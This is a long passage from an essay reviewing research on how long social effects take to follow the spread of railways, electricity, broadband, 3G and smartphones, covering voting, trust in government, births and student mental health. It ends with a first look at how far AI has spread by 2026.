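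Roads probably also mattered for settlement, since suburban families had to travel to work. When Lewis and Severnini accounted for the interstate highways, both the highways and early electricity still had separate effects on population. This suggests that neither effect was merely a result of the other, but it doesn't show whether early electricity would have had as large an effect without good roads.

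American farm families had credit, which is the complement to electricity most clearly missing in poorer countries. Its absence may be one reason the rural Rwandans whom Masselus and colleagues studied used so little power. Burlig and Preonas studied a national programme in India that reached more than 400,000 villages. They found limited economic effects after three to five years, with good returns in large villages and losses in small ones. Chakravorty and Pelli (2021), in *Electrification and development*, note that the benefits of electrification may depend on whether households can borrow. Lewis and Severnini suspect the same, but they think researchers still have to measure how much of the difference credit explains.

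## The internet: voting, trust, family life and mental health

A lag counted from the arrival of "the internet" means little, because a family that went online in 1997 got a very different service from one that went online in 2012. By contrast, farms that got electricity in 1936 and 1955 received much the same current. Researchers have mostly studied one stage of the internet's rollout at a time.

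Dial-up, the slow connection of the 1990s, ran over any ordinary telephone line. Nearly every home with a telephone could get it at about the same time, so there are few unconnected places to compare. Broadband needed new equipment at the telephone exchange, so it reached different places in different years. Germany's main phone company first sold it to households in July 1999 and had 2,900 subscribers by the end of that year. In the United Kingdom, the share of homes with broadband rose from 6 percent in 2003 to 74 percent in 2011.

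*3G*, the third generation of mobile networks, let people browse freely and send video from a phone. In the average European region, coverage rose from 37 to 90 percent of the population between 2007 and 2017. People needed a *smartphone* to make much use of it, and Apple's iPhone, the first modern one, went on sale in June 2007. *Social media* ran on existing networks. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and admitted the general public in September 2006. How useful it was to each person depended on how many of their friends had joined.

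The later stages also changed how people used the earlier ones. A broadband study that ends in 2008 covers years when most people read web pages at a desk, but someone who got the same cable in 2012 probably used it for Facebook.

### Turnout in Germany and England

Telephone companies prefer to install broadband where customers are well off, and well-off people vote more. Simply comparing places with and without broadband would therefore make the internet look better for turnout than it is. In *E-lections*, Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014) avoided this problem by using an accident of the German telephone network. Almost all German broadband at the time was DSL, which runs over copper telephone wires and stops working when the wire from the exchange is longer than about 4,200 metres. West German planners had fixed the layout of the exchanges in the 1960s, when the length of the wire made no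 difference to a telephone call.

Falck and colleagues studied 3,333 small West German municipalities that had no exchange of their own. They compared neighbouring municipalities connected to the same exchange, some within 4,200 metres of it and some farther away. Broadband availability was about 14 percentage points lower in those beyond that distance. They measured how turnout changed between the elections of 1995–99, before broadband, and those of 2004–08.

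Going from no broadband availability to full availability lowered turnout by about 3.6 percentage points. A second comparison used 1,800 municipalities that were all too far from their exchange, some of which the company could rewire to a closer one. The estimated drop there was 3.4 points. At the rate broadband actually spread, this effect explains more than a third of the fall in turnout in these places. Without the comparison by wire length, the estimate was 0.4 points and indistinguishable from zero.

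Falck and colleagues think that people with broadband watched less television, which was the main source of national political news, and spent more time on entertainment. The fall in turnout came mainly in state and federal elections, and no type of party gained consistently. Turnout had followed the same path on both sides of the threshold in the 1990s, which supports the view that broadband caused the fall. They found no clear effect in East Germany, where the places that missed out had an early kind of fibre that could not carry DSL, but the margin of error there was wide enough to include an effect as large as the western one.

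The lag was at most nine years from the launch of DSL. The effect could have appeared anywhere between a few months and nine years after a municipality got its own connection, because the study covers only one round of elections before broadband and one after.

Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019), in *Internet and Politics*, had figures on broadband adoption as well as access. They matched the number of subscribers at each British telephone exchange to local elections in 7,707 English wards from 2006 to 2010. They used rain as an instrument for broadband adoption, because water gets into cables and joints, which makes broadband less reliable and slows its spread. They controlled for rain on election day and during the April campaign, since bad weather can also keep voters at home.

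An extra percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout by about 0.21 points. The decline was concentrated in wards with more young, less educated and lower-status residents. Gavazza and colleagues also found that councils in areas with more broadband spent and taxed less. The cuts seem to have been deepest in social housing and social services, which matter most to the people who had stopped voting. The researchers consider these findings less conclusive than the one on turnout.

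Multiplied by the 68-point rise in British broadband between 2003 and 2011, the turnout estimate implies a loss of 14 points, which is hard to believe when average turnout was 43 percent. The estimate reflects small differences between nearby wards and probably doesn't extend to the whole country. Gavazza and colleagues also could not control for permanent differences between individual wards, because more than 40 percent of the wards appear in only one election. The finding that broadband lowered turnout is more reliable than the estimated size of the effect, partly because rain made no clear difference to turnout in the local elections of 1996 to 2000, before broadband.

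They matched each May election to broadband subscriptions in the previous December. The five-month lag is therefore an assumption, like Melander's one-year lag for the Swedish movements.

### How the Italian result turned around

In Italy, a similar decline in turnout disappeared a few years later. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) followed Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013. Their design also relied on the old telephone network. To offer broadband, the phone company had to run fibre to a local exchange from a higher-level one, so municipalities farther from the higher-level exchange cost more to connect. They compared how turnout changed in near and distant municipalities once broadband became available, assuming that distance would not otherwise have begun to affect turnout at that time.

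Broadband began to spread after 2001, and Italians elected a parliament in 2006, 2008 and 2013. Sobbrio, Durante and Campante (2013), summarising an early version of their work, reported that going from no broadband coverage to at least 50 percent lowered turnout by two to three points in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Parties outside the two main coalitions suffered most. They concluded that broadband had drawn disenchanted voters out of ordinary politics.

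Those voters had not lost interest, though. Where broadband spread, people formed more local protest groups through a website linked to the comedian Beppe Grillo. From 2008 some of these groups ran candidates in local elections, and they later joined together in the Five Star Movement, which won more votes than any other party in the 2013 parliamentary election. By then broadband's negative effect on turnout had essentially disappeared, and broadband was helping the Five Star Movement and other new parties that campaigned online.

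The published abstract describes the turnout effect as "essentially reversed after 2008", which could mean either that the loss was undone or that broadband ended up raising turnout. The 2013 summary supports the first reading, that turnout in connected places recovered to about where it would have been without broadband. The effect on outsider parties did change direction, since broadband reduced their votes in 2006 and 2008 and increased them in 2013.

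A forecaster in 2010 could not easily have predicted this. The German data ended in 2008 and the English data in 2010. Both showed, using different instruments, that broadband lowered turnout, and so did the data from the first two Italian elections. That was correct for the first response, but the second took longer because somebody had to notice the disenchanted voters, organise them and build a party.

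The usual measures of lag do not work for an effect that reverses. If an effect falls to −3 points and then returns to zero, its final size is zero, so there is no half-effect lag and no share of the final effect to plot. Only the dated estimates are useful. The fall in turnout appeared within about five to seven years of the start of the rollout, and the recovery came between the 2008 and 2013 elections, roughly seven to twelve years after the start.

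The seven to twelve years can't be assumed to apply to another technology, because the recovery may have depended on a party that happened to appear when it did, as the Danish schools depended on Grundtvig's movement. *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era* (Poy and Schueller, 2016) gives some support to this view. It found that a local policy in northern Italy that brought broadband to places without it raised turnout in national elections. These late-connected places seem to have skipped the disenchanted phase and its loss of turnout, perhaps because online politics already existed when they were connected. Poy and Schueller also found shifts in the parties' vote shares but thought these would probably not last.

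The internet's early effect on turnout differed between countries. In Malaysia, where one coalition had held power for forty years, Luke Miner found higher turnout in areas with more internet use and concluded that the internet had helped to end the coalition's monopoly on power. Malaysians who went online probably gained political information, while German voters who gave up television news for entertainment lost it.

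### Trust in government

The best test of that idea is *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019), which combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of about 840,000 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. It compared changes in opinion between regions that got 3G at different times.

In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained 3G access over the decade. This lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points. The overall fall in approval was about as large as the fall that accompanied a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but little else, had no such effect. 3G did not make people less satisfied with their lives,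 so general unhappiness cannot explain the fall in confidence or the rise in perceived corruption.

The answer depended heavily on censorship:

- Where the government censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, although it brought just as many people online.
- Where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, the fall was largest.
- In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Germany and Japan, approval *rose*.

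Guriev and colleagues conclude that voters were learning whether their government was better or worse than they had believed, and changing their opinion of it accordingly. A typical increase in reported corruption incidents lowered the share who thought the government clean by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage, and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points in regions without 3G. This is good evidence that accurate news spread over the network, but the researchers had no data to test how much false news did too.

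The timing is unusually clear. Guriev and colleagues looked at regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a single year, with an average jump of 76 points. Approval did not change beforehand and fell right after the jump, so the onset lag was about a year or less. However, Gallup had interviews from both before and after the jump in only 219 regions of 36 countries. Guriev and colleagues also calculate that their check would reliably detect an earlier downward drift only if approval fell each year by about half the whole estimated effect, so they could have missed a slower decline.

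The effect on trust after the first year or two is less clear. When the effect of past coverage was estimated year by year, the figure for two years back was still negative but no longer distinguishable from zero. Trust may recover, or the data may be too noisy to tell. The effect of 3G was about as large late in the period as early on, which suggests that it came more from the technology than from the politics of a particular year.

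Disappointed voters in Europe turned to populist parties. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries from 2007 to 2018, a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Turnout fell by 2 points. So the internet could still keep people from voting despite the recovery in Italy, and each new stage of the rollout could restart the process in places where broadband's effect had already ended.

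### Meeting, marrying and having children

In *Disintermediating your friends*, Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) asked American couples in a 2017 national survey how they had met. Of the heterosexual couples who met in 2017, 39 percent had met online, compared with 22 percent in 2009. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013, about eighteen years after the first large dating website opened. The study has no comparison group without internet access, so it can't show whether the internet changed how many people found a partner or only where they found one.

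*The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates* (Bellou, 2015) compares places in the United States where households took up broadband at different speeds. Faster adoption was associated with more marriages among people aged 21 to 30. If that is right, the internet did more than replace introductions by friends, at least before smartphones.

Broadband's effect on births differed between groups of women. Guldi and Herbst (2017), in *Offline effects of online connecting*, estimated that the spread of broadband explains at least 7 percent of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007. Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019), in *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?*, applied the method of Falck and colleagues to a German household survey and found that broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over. These women were also more likely to work from home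 or part-time, so broadband probably made it easier to combine work with raising a child.

A national birth rate combines these groups, so it could stay flat while the internet lowered births among teenagers and raised them among graduates. Similarly, a rise and a later fall could cancel out in the railway studies.

### Smartphones and the fall in births since 2007

American births per woman of childbearing age have fallen by 22 percent since 2007, and the teenage birth rate has fallen by about 70 percent. Economists first blamed the recession that began at the end of 2007, but births kept falling after the economy recovered, according to Michigan Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026). ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy, It Was a Phone* (2026) argues that access to contraception and abortion changed too little and at the wrong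 time to explain the decline, and that housing or child care costs can hardly explain a fall in unplanned births among the young. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine had examined and rejected the usual explanations.

In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) studied the smartphone's effect on births. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through the phone company AT&T, so young women could use one properly only where AT&T had mobile broadband. Myers and Hooper compared births in places with and without this coverage, before and after the launch, giving more weight to the places without coverage that most resembled those with it.

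According to *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, access to the iPhone lowered births by 4.5 to 8 percent among women aged 15 to 19, by 3.2 to 6.6 percent among women in their early twenties, and by less among older women. The researchers, quoted in Nova News' *Smartphones linked to declining birth rates, studies suggest*, attribute the decline to young people spending less time with friends in person, having less sex and watching more pornography. They do not claim that the phone was the only cause.

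Nathan Hudson and Hernan Moscoso Boedo of the University of Cincinnati reached a similar conclusion about 4G, the faster successor to 3G. The university's *Pocket-sized population threat* (2026) reports that births in the United States and Britain fell first and fastest in areas that got high-speed mobile service earliest. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also compared 128 countries and found that teenage births fell faster once smartphones were common. This comparison is weaker evidence because it relies on matching national trends.

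Particle News' *Studies tie smartphone spread to sharp drop in birth rates* lists the main objections. One is that American teenage births had been falling long before the iPhone. This would undermine Myers and Hooper's design only if births were already set to fall faster in the places with AT&T coverage, since a shared trend affects both sets of places. The second objection, that AT&T built its network first in wealthier areas, raises that possibility. The weighting adjusts only for the differences that Myers and Hooper could measure.

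The third objection, about the recession, is harder to answer than it looks. Births didn't rebound afterward, which is a good argument that the recession didn't cause the whole decline. But the iPhone was exclusive to AT&T from 2007 to 2011, almost exactly when the recession and its aftermath were hitting some places harder than others. If job losses were worse where AT&T had coverage, the estimated effect of the phone would include some of the effect of those losses.

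The timing also makes smartphones a poor explanation for the first year of the decline. The iPhone could not have affected births until the spring of 2008, about nine months after it went on sale, and few teenagers had one that early. 4G networks arrived later, around 2010 in the United States and 2012 in Britain. But smartphones may well have made the decline steeper and longer.

Myers and Hooper estimate a reduction of 4.5 to 8 percent, which is a noticeable part of the drop in teenage births up to 2011 but a small part of the 70 percent fall since 2007. Phones could still account for the rest if their effect grew as more people owned them and spent more time on them. The researchers couldn't test this, because they lost their comparison group when other companies began selling the iPhone in 2011.

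Nobody knows yet whether these births were prevented or postponed. Women who were 15 to 19 in 2008 are 33 to 37 in 2026, and the youngest of them won't reach 45 until 2038. Bailey and Collins could settle a similar question about household appliances only because the women they studied had finished having children.

### Mental health on campus

Facebook opened at different colleges at different times, which let researchers study the rollout of social media itself. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates Facebook opened at 775 American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to a large national survey of students' health. They compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not have it yet.

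After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, roughly a fifth of the effect other researchers have found for losing a job. More students also reported that poor mental health was hurting their academic work. The effect was larger among students who were more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, so Braghieri and colleagues think these comparisons were the main reason for the decline.

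They also compared students at the same college in the same term who had been exposed for different lengths of time because they enrolled at different times. Those with longer exposure were worse off, so the effect began within a few terms and was still increasing at the longest exposures in the data.

The study could follow the effect for only a short time, because Facebook's rollout to colleges took less than two years and soon no colleges without it were left for comparison. Comparing students by year of enrolment extends the period a little, but only until they graduate. The estimate also applies to an early version of Facebook, which students opened on a computer to look at people from their own college. It had no "like" button until 2009, and students didn't yet carry it on their phones. The rollout can't show whether users of today's social media would experience the same lag or the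 same effect.

### Which lags are still open

In the table, the last column gives what the data end too early to show.

| Effect | Count starts | Count ends | Lag | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower turnout in West Germany (Falck and colleagues) | Launch of DSL, 1999 | Elections of 2004–08 | 9 years at most | Whether it recovered after 2008 |
| Lower turnout in England (Gavazza and colleagues) | Subscriptions in December | Election in May | 5 months, by assumption | Whether it recovered after 2010 |
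| Lower turnout in Italy (Campante and colleagues) | Broadband starts to spread, 2001 | Elections of 2006 and 2008 | 5 to 7 years at most | Nothing, since the effect later went away |
| Turnout recovers in Italy (Campante and colleagues) | Broadband starts to spread, 2001 | Election of 2013 | 7 to 12 years | Whether the recovery lasted |
| Lower approval of governments (Guriev and colleagues) | 3G coverage jumps in a region | Next survey | About 1 year | Whether trust returns after 2 years |
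| Fewer births to young American women (Myers and Hooper) | iPhone goes on sale, 2007 | Births by 2011 | 4 years at most | How many children they have by 45 |
| Worse mental health among American students (Braghieri and colleagues) | Facebook opens at a college | Later survey of students | A few terms | Whether it lasts into adulthood |

More years of data will settle some of these questions. Once the women who were teenagers in 2008 are past childbearing age, researchers can count how many children they had. But the comparison that would link that number to the iPhone lasted less than four years, and later data can't extend it.

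## Comparing the three records

Researchers counted the lags for railways, electricity and the internet from different events and used different data. The table compares eleven of the best-documented effects, ordered from population to politics and culture. It leaves out studies that assumed the lag, such as Melander's on the Swedish movements. "At most" marks an upper limit set by gaps in the data, and an empty cell means no study has established the figure.

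| Outcome | Count starts | Count ends | Onset lag | Time to a stable level | Timing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population: Swedish railway towns outgrow others | First wave of lines, 1855–70 | Gap in 1870, steady from about 1900 | 15 years at most | 30 to 45 years | Fair. Berger and Enflo have no figures between 1855 and 1870 |
| Population: Danish railway parishes outgrow others | Parish gets a line | Next census | About 20 years at most | | Weak. Görges and colleagues rely on censuses 10 to 21 years apart |
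| Population: births in Europe stay higher where rail access improves | Decade of improvement | Births in the same decade | 10 years at most | | Fair. Ciccarelli and colleagues date it to the nearest decade |
| Population: American counties with early power outgrow late ones | Better access in the 1930s | Gap in 1970 | 30 to 40 years | More than 60 years | Good. Lewis and Severnini have a census every ten years to 2000 |
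| Population: fewer births to young American women | iPhone goes on sale, 2007 | Births by 2011 | 4 years at most | | Fair. Myers and Hooper lose their comparison group in 2011 |
| Politics: more strikes in Sweden | Grid spreads from 1900 | Strikes by 1920 | 20 years at most | | Weak. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo cover the whole period together |
| Politics: lower turnout in Italy | Broadband starts to spread, 2001 | Elections of 2006 and 2008 | 5 to 7 years at most | | Fair. Campante and colleagues have only a few elections |
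| Politics: lower approval of governments | 3G coverage jumps in a region | Next survey | About 1 year | | Good. Guriev and colleagues have yearly surveys |
| Culture: more Danish folk schools and community houses nearby | Parish gets a line | Higher local density | 15 to 20 years | | Weak. The effect is not robust to added controls |
| Culture: more American women in paid work | Grid expansion in the 1910s | Younger women enter work | Roughly a generation | | Weak. Vidart infers it from differences between age groups |
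| Culture: worse mental health among American students | Facebook opens at a college | Later survey of students | A few terms | | Good for the onset. Braghieri and colleagues could not follow it for long |

The Swedish towns are the only case in which researchers followed an effect until it stopped growing. In the American counties, the gap was still widening in 2000. Averaging the onset column would also be a mistake, because six of the eleven entries are upper limits and the true lags could be only a year or two.

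### What sets the length of a lag

One possible reason for the lag is that the network was incomplete, since a line is worth more when it leads somewhere. Until 1883 no railway ferry crossed the Great Belt, the strait between Copenhagen's island and the rest of Denmark, which made journeys and freight slower and more expensive. Görges and colleagues found that the railway's effect on schools and community houses appeared in the 1880s. They also found about 30 percent more migrants from other counties in parishes connected between 1881 and 1901, but no such gain in parishes connected earlier. This is what we would expect if people had been waiting for the network to join up. But the movement behind the schools was also growing stronger in the 1880s, and we can't separate the two effects with these data.

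When a network is completed is a poor guide to when its effects end. Berger and Enflo found little sign that the lead of the Swedish towns that got railways first shrank, even though the network eventually reached nearly all towns. If their only advantage had been having trains sooner, it should have shrunk. Berger found in *Railroads and rural industrialization* that rural areas the Swedish trunk lines happened to cross also grew and industrialised faster for the next fifty years. In the American counties, most of the gap opened after nearly every farm had power.

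Some effects came late or never came because people lacked the goods and skills needed to use the new infrastructure. American farm families could borrow to buy appliances, whereas Masselus and colleagues found that electricity use in rural Rwanda stayed low for up to ten years. Auth mentions an experiment in Kenya in which researchers extended the grid to randomly chosen places and found no economically meaningful effect 5 to 15 months later. Fifteen months is too short to tell a slow effect from none. The Rwandan result is more informative because use there had stopped growing.

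Who has to invest, and when, also matters. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, compared five general-purpose technologies to see what they implied for 5G mobile networks. They point out that someone must pay for the whole track or grid before it is of any use, while people can buy computers a few at a time as they find uses for them. Much of the waiting for railways therefore comes before access, while more of the waiting for computers comes afterwards, so lags counted from access could differ for this reason alone.

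A third candidate is the replacement of one generation by the next. Vidart's account of women's employment depends on it, because electricity created jobs that required schooling, which only the young could still get. If only people aged 18 or younger respond, everyone retires at 65 and all age groups are the same size, half of the workforce will turn over in about 24 years and all of it in 47, however quickly the power lines went up.

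Young people also reacted most to broadband in English local elections, and students reacted to Facebook within a few terms. The lag probably depends on the kind of decision, since few people go back to school at forty but anyone can choose not to vote at the next election. Generational replacement therefore sets a minimum lag only for choices that people seldom revisit.

Organisations and laws can lengthen or shorten a lag. In Italy, disenchanted voters returned to the polls only after someone had founded a party for them. In Sweden, school inspectors were already in post and quickly made use of the trains. Berger and Enflo note that Sweden abolished its guilds in 1846 and let people set up private businesses in 1864. Those reforms may partly explain why the railway towns grew quickly. The table does not show slow responses by national lawmakers, because a national law reaches connected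 and unconnected places at once. Cave and colleagues give the example of the antitrust laws that followed the railway trusts.

The last candidate is a second technology that builds on the first. Indonesian villagers needed electricity before they could watch television, so a lag measured from the arrival of electricity includes the time it took them to get a television. A quick succession of technologies can also delay effects. Cave and colleagues describe how a new version may replace the old one before firms have built anything on it, a problem that researchers have seen in successive generations of mobile networks. Newer technologies also make the Italian recovery hard to interpret, because by 2013 many voters had smartphones and social media and were not responding to the same internet as in 2006.

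Each of the five explanations fits some of the eleven cases but not others. I would not rank them, because with so many explanations and so few cases, almost any ranking could be defended.

### Population, politics and culture in order

Ogburn's theory suggests that culture should respond last. In the table, onset lags run from under 4 years to 40 years for population, from 1 to 20 years for politics, and from a few terms to a generation for culture. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the table does not show a regular order.

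Within each technology, some changes came before others. For the Danish railways, Görges and colleagues conclude that new ideas arrived before most of the economic change, though the lags in the table are too imprecise to confirm it. After rural electrification in the United States, land prices rose within ten years and population followed decades later. Lewis and Severnini assumed this order in their economic model, in which prices adjust at once and people move slowly. With the internet, political change came first, with approval of governments falling within about a year of a jump in 3G coverage.

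Some of the difference between the measured lags comes from how often the data were collected. Pollsters ask about governments every year, while census takers count people every ten years, so two effects with the same true lag could appear years apart.

A more promising pattern is that the lag grows with the number of people who have to act. One person can lose faith in a government in a week. A couple needs at least nine months to have a child, and a folk high school needs a founder, a building and enough pupils. Opinions would then change first, followed by births and then new institutions, which roughly fits 3G, the iPhone and the Danish schools. However, it is easy to find a pattern in eleven rows, so this one needs testing on cases from outside the table.

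### Whether lags are getting shorter

The evidence that people cite for faster change mostly concerns *adoption lags*, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated them for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They rarely knew when a technology had first arrived, so they inferred the date from the shape of the curve of its use. Leaving out their adjustments for income, the curve is:

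ln *U* = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

*U* is the amount in use in year *t*, such as tonnes of steamships. *τ* is the year of invention, *D* is the adoption lag, and *a* sets the height of the curve. Use grows at a rate of *b* + *c*/(*t* − *τ* − *D*), so growth is fast just after the technology arrives and then slows toward *b*. Comin and Hobijn took *b* and *c* from American data. If growth in a country's use was still slowing sharply, they concluded that the technology had arrived recently.

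For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lag is 25 years for the United States and 171 for Nigeria. These dates are estimates from a fitted model, and the fit is poor for some countries. The model can't reproduce the loss of almost all of Japan's merchant fleet in the Second World War, and it explains only 14 percent of the variation in the Japanese data.

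The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the published version of Comin and Hobijn (2010). They had discarded nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates as implausible because they dated a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries did.

On average, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn remark that it can't go on forever. The internet, which they and later researchers date to the early 1980s, took about six years to arrive, so at 4.3 years per decade the lag would reach zero for a technology invented in the late 1990s.

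Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, fitted a constant percentage decline in adoption lags to data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Their trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached a typical Western country after about 37 years and a typical country elsewhere after about 79. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap in arrival has almost closed.

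They also used the height of the curve to estimate intensity of use. After adjusting for income, they found that the average non-Western country used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and that the shortfall was larger for newer technologies. Poorer countries now get technologies sooner but make relatively less use of them. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito add that the logistic curve no longer fits once researchers count how much each adopter uses a technology. A forecaster who fits that curve to the share of adopters therefore can't assume it also describes use.

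*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies. It finds average lags of 75 to 78 years for railways, 49 for electricity, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G. It also reports that developing economies use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones, but its 4G data measure access, by counting the people who live within reach of a network. Given the Rwandan study, it would be useful to know how much those people use it.

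The newest technologies are not all fast, either. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37. The starting points explain part of the contrast. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell, but 4G from its 2009 commercial launch in Norway. Their data also stop in 2023, so a country that gets 4G twenty years after the launch can't yet raise the average.

An adoption lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and the consequence lag starts at about that arrival. Suppose a social effect always appears 30 years after a technology arrives. With the average adoption lags above, it would appear 79 years after the invention of electricity and 36 years after the invention of the internet. Society would seem to be changing about twice as fast, even though it took just as long to respond to each technology once it arrived.

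Recent technologies also look faster because their slow effects have not had time to appear. If every technology had three effects, with lags of 2, 15 and 40 years, a historian in 2026 could see all three for a technology that arrived in 1930, and their average lag would be 19 years. For one that arrived in 2007, only the first two effects would be visible, and the average would be 8.5 years. For one that arrived in 2015, only the first would be visible, with a lag of 2 years. The average observed lag would fall even though people reacted no faster.

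The older records have the opposite defect. A railway effect that took two years may appear in the table as "15 years at most" because nobody collected data between counts. Both defects exaggerate the speed of recent change relative to past change.

A fair comparison would look only at effects that appeared within, say, fifteen years of access. The effects found in Swedish towns, Swedish schools and American land prices all qualify, as do the changes in turnout and trust after the internet arrived. The upper limits on the lags are longer for the older technologies, but they don't rule out lags as short as the internet's. The lag between access and social effects may have shortened, particularly for opinions, which now travel by phone, but these studies do not establish this.

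### Perez's two periods

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, describes this history as a common sequence that whole societies pass through, rather than a separate lag for each effect. Perez's 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* divides each revolution into an *installation* period and a *deployment* period. During installation, investors pour money into new industries and infrastructure, while older trades and regions decline. Resentment builds until there is a political crisis. If governments then create suitable institutions, deployment follows and the gains spread widely.

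In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Perez dates the starts of five revolutions to the 1770s, 1830s, 1870s, 1910s and 1970s, 40 to 60 years apart. Mass production began with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Fascism and communism flourished about twenty years later, in the 1930s. Full deployment came a little over thirty years after the assembly line, with the welfare state and the boom of 1945 to 1971.

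The scheme has an advantage over the table because it covers changes in whole societies, such as the welfare state, which comparisons between connected and unconnected places can't detect. It predicts that populism will peak around the middle of a technological revolution, and that broad gains will come only after new institutions are in place, however good the technology is.

The dates are the weak part of Perez's theory. Perez starts the present revolution, in information and communications technology, with the microprocessor in the 1970s. Deployment should have begun soon after 2000 if it had followed the timetable of mass production. Writing in 2024, Perez said that this revolution had "lasted much longer than previous ones" and that its golden age was still only possible. If the crisis in the middle can run twenty years over without counting against the theory, forecasters can't use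 the theory to predict when anything will happen.

The cause of the upheaval is also uncertain. The 1930s followed a world war and a financial collapse, so fascism and communism had other sources of support. In Guriev and colleagues' data, populists gained as 3G spread, but approval of governments rose in the least corrupt countries. This suggests that populists' gains came more from voters learning about their governments than from resentment among people displaced by the technology, though both could have contributed. Cave and colleagues warn in general that the order of past events doesn't show what caused them and may not repeat. Computing, for example, has alternated between general and specialised designs.

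The scheme would be wrong if broad gains came without new institutions, or if governments built the institutions and the gains did not follow. A test would have to specify the country, measure and years in advance.

Perez's article treats AI as a late part of the digital revolution, comparable to plastics midway through mass production. If that is right, the institutions that AI's effects depend on may already be fifty years into their adjustment, and forecasters who start counting from the first chatbots would predict that those effects will arrive later than they do.

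### What is missing from the set

Railways, electricity and the internet make a small *reference class*, the set of past cases from which forecasters take a starting estimate. They are not independent, since the internet runs on the grid. Most of the studies come from rich countries. Evidence from Rwanda, India and Kenya suggests that in poorer places access more often leads to little use and few economic effects, at least for years.

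People study these three technologies because they succeeded. Nobody has compiled a matching record of networks that engineers expected to change society but that stalled. Success was not always obvious at the time, either. Cave and colleagues note that gas companies were still competing with electricity companies for the household market in the 1930s, and that a technology whose value depends on the number of users can fail if take-up is slow.

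The set can therefore suggest how long an effect takes if it happens, but not how likely it is to happen. A forecaster needs both figures. If 60 percent of the effects that happen do so within twenty years, but only half of expected effects ever happen, an expected effect has a 30 percent chance of happening within twenty years.

Journals also prefer to publish studies that find an effect. If researchers test 100 possible consequences of a technology, 10 of which are real, and detect half of the real ones, they will have 5 true findings. At the usual 5% threshold, about 4 or 5 of the other 90 will look significant by chance. If journals publish only the significant results, nearly half of the published consequences will be false.

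Selective reporting could make the published lags too short or too long. A researcher who finds nothing after five years may drop the project, and a slow effect then goes unrecorded. Or they may keep adding years and outcomes until something turns up, and a chance result gets published as a long lag. The fifteen-year lag for the Danish community houses could be an example of the second problem, so a forecaster should give it much less weight than the one-year lag for trust in government.

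## How far AI has spread and what effects have been measured

Applying these lags to AI depends on when its rollout began, which as of December 2026 could be fourteen years ago or only just now. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, align the timelines of electricity, computers, the internet and AI by three events: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a product that became the mass standard. For AI they choose AlexNet, an image-recognition program from November 2012; GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019; and ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. GPT-2 and the models behind ChatGPT are *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it.

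The release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the weakest of these starting dates, because few people outside research and programming ever used it, whereas anyone could buy the first mass-market computers in a shop in 1977. Esposito and Zhang report that 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2. Computers took sixteen years from 1977 to reach that level, and the internet reached 42 percent six years after it opened to commerce in 1995. AI therefore took about as long as the internet to spread this far if the count starts with GPT-2, and a little over half as long if it starts with ChatGPT.

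The table adds start points based on use and on physical capacity.

| Start point | Date | Years to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | November 2012 | 14 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Nearly 8 |
| ChatGPT opens to the public | November 2022 | 4 |
| Half of working-age Americans use generative AI | Spring 2025 | About 1.5 |
| Half of the AI computing power of late 2025 is in place | About May 2025 | About 1.5 |
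| A quarter of American firms use AI | About October 2026 | Almost none |
| Half of American firms use AI | Not yet reached | |
| AI assists a tenth of American working hours | Not yet reached | |

### Users, firms and working hours

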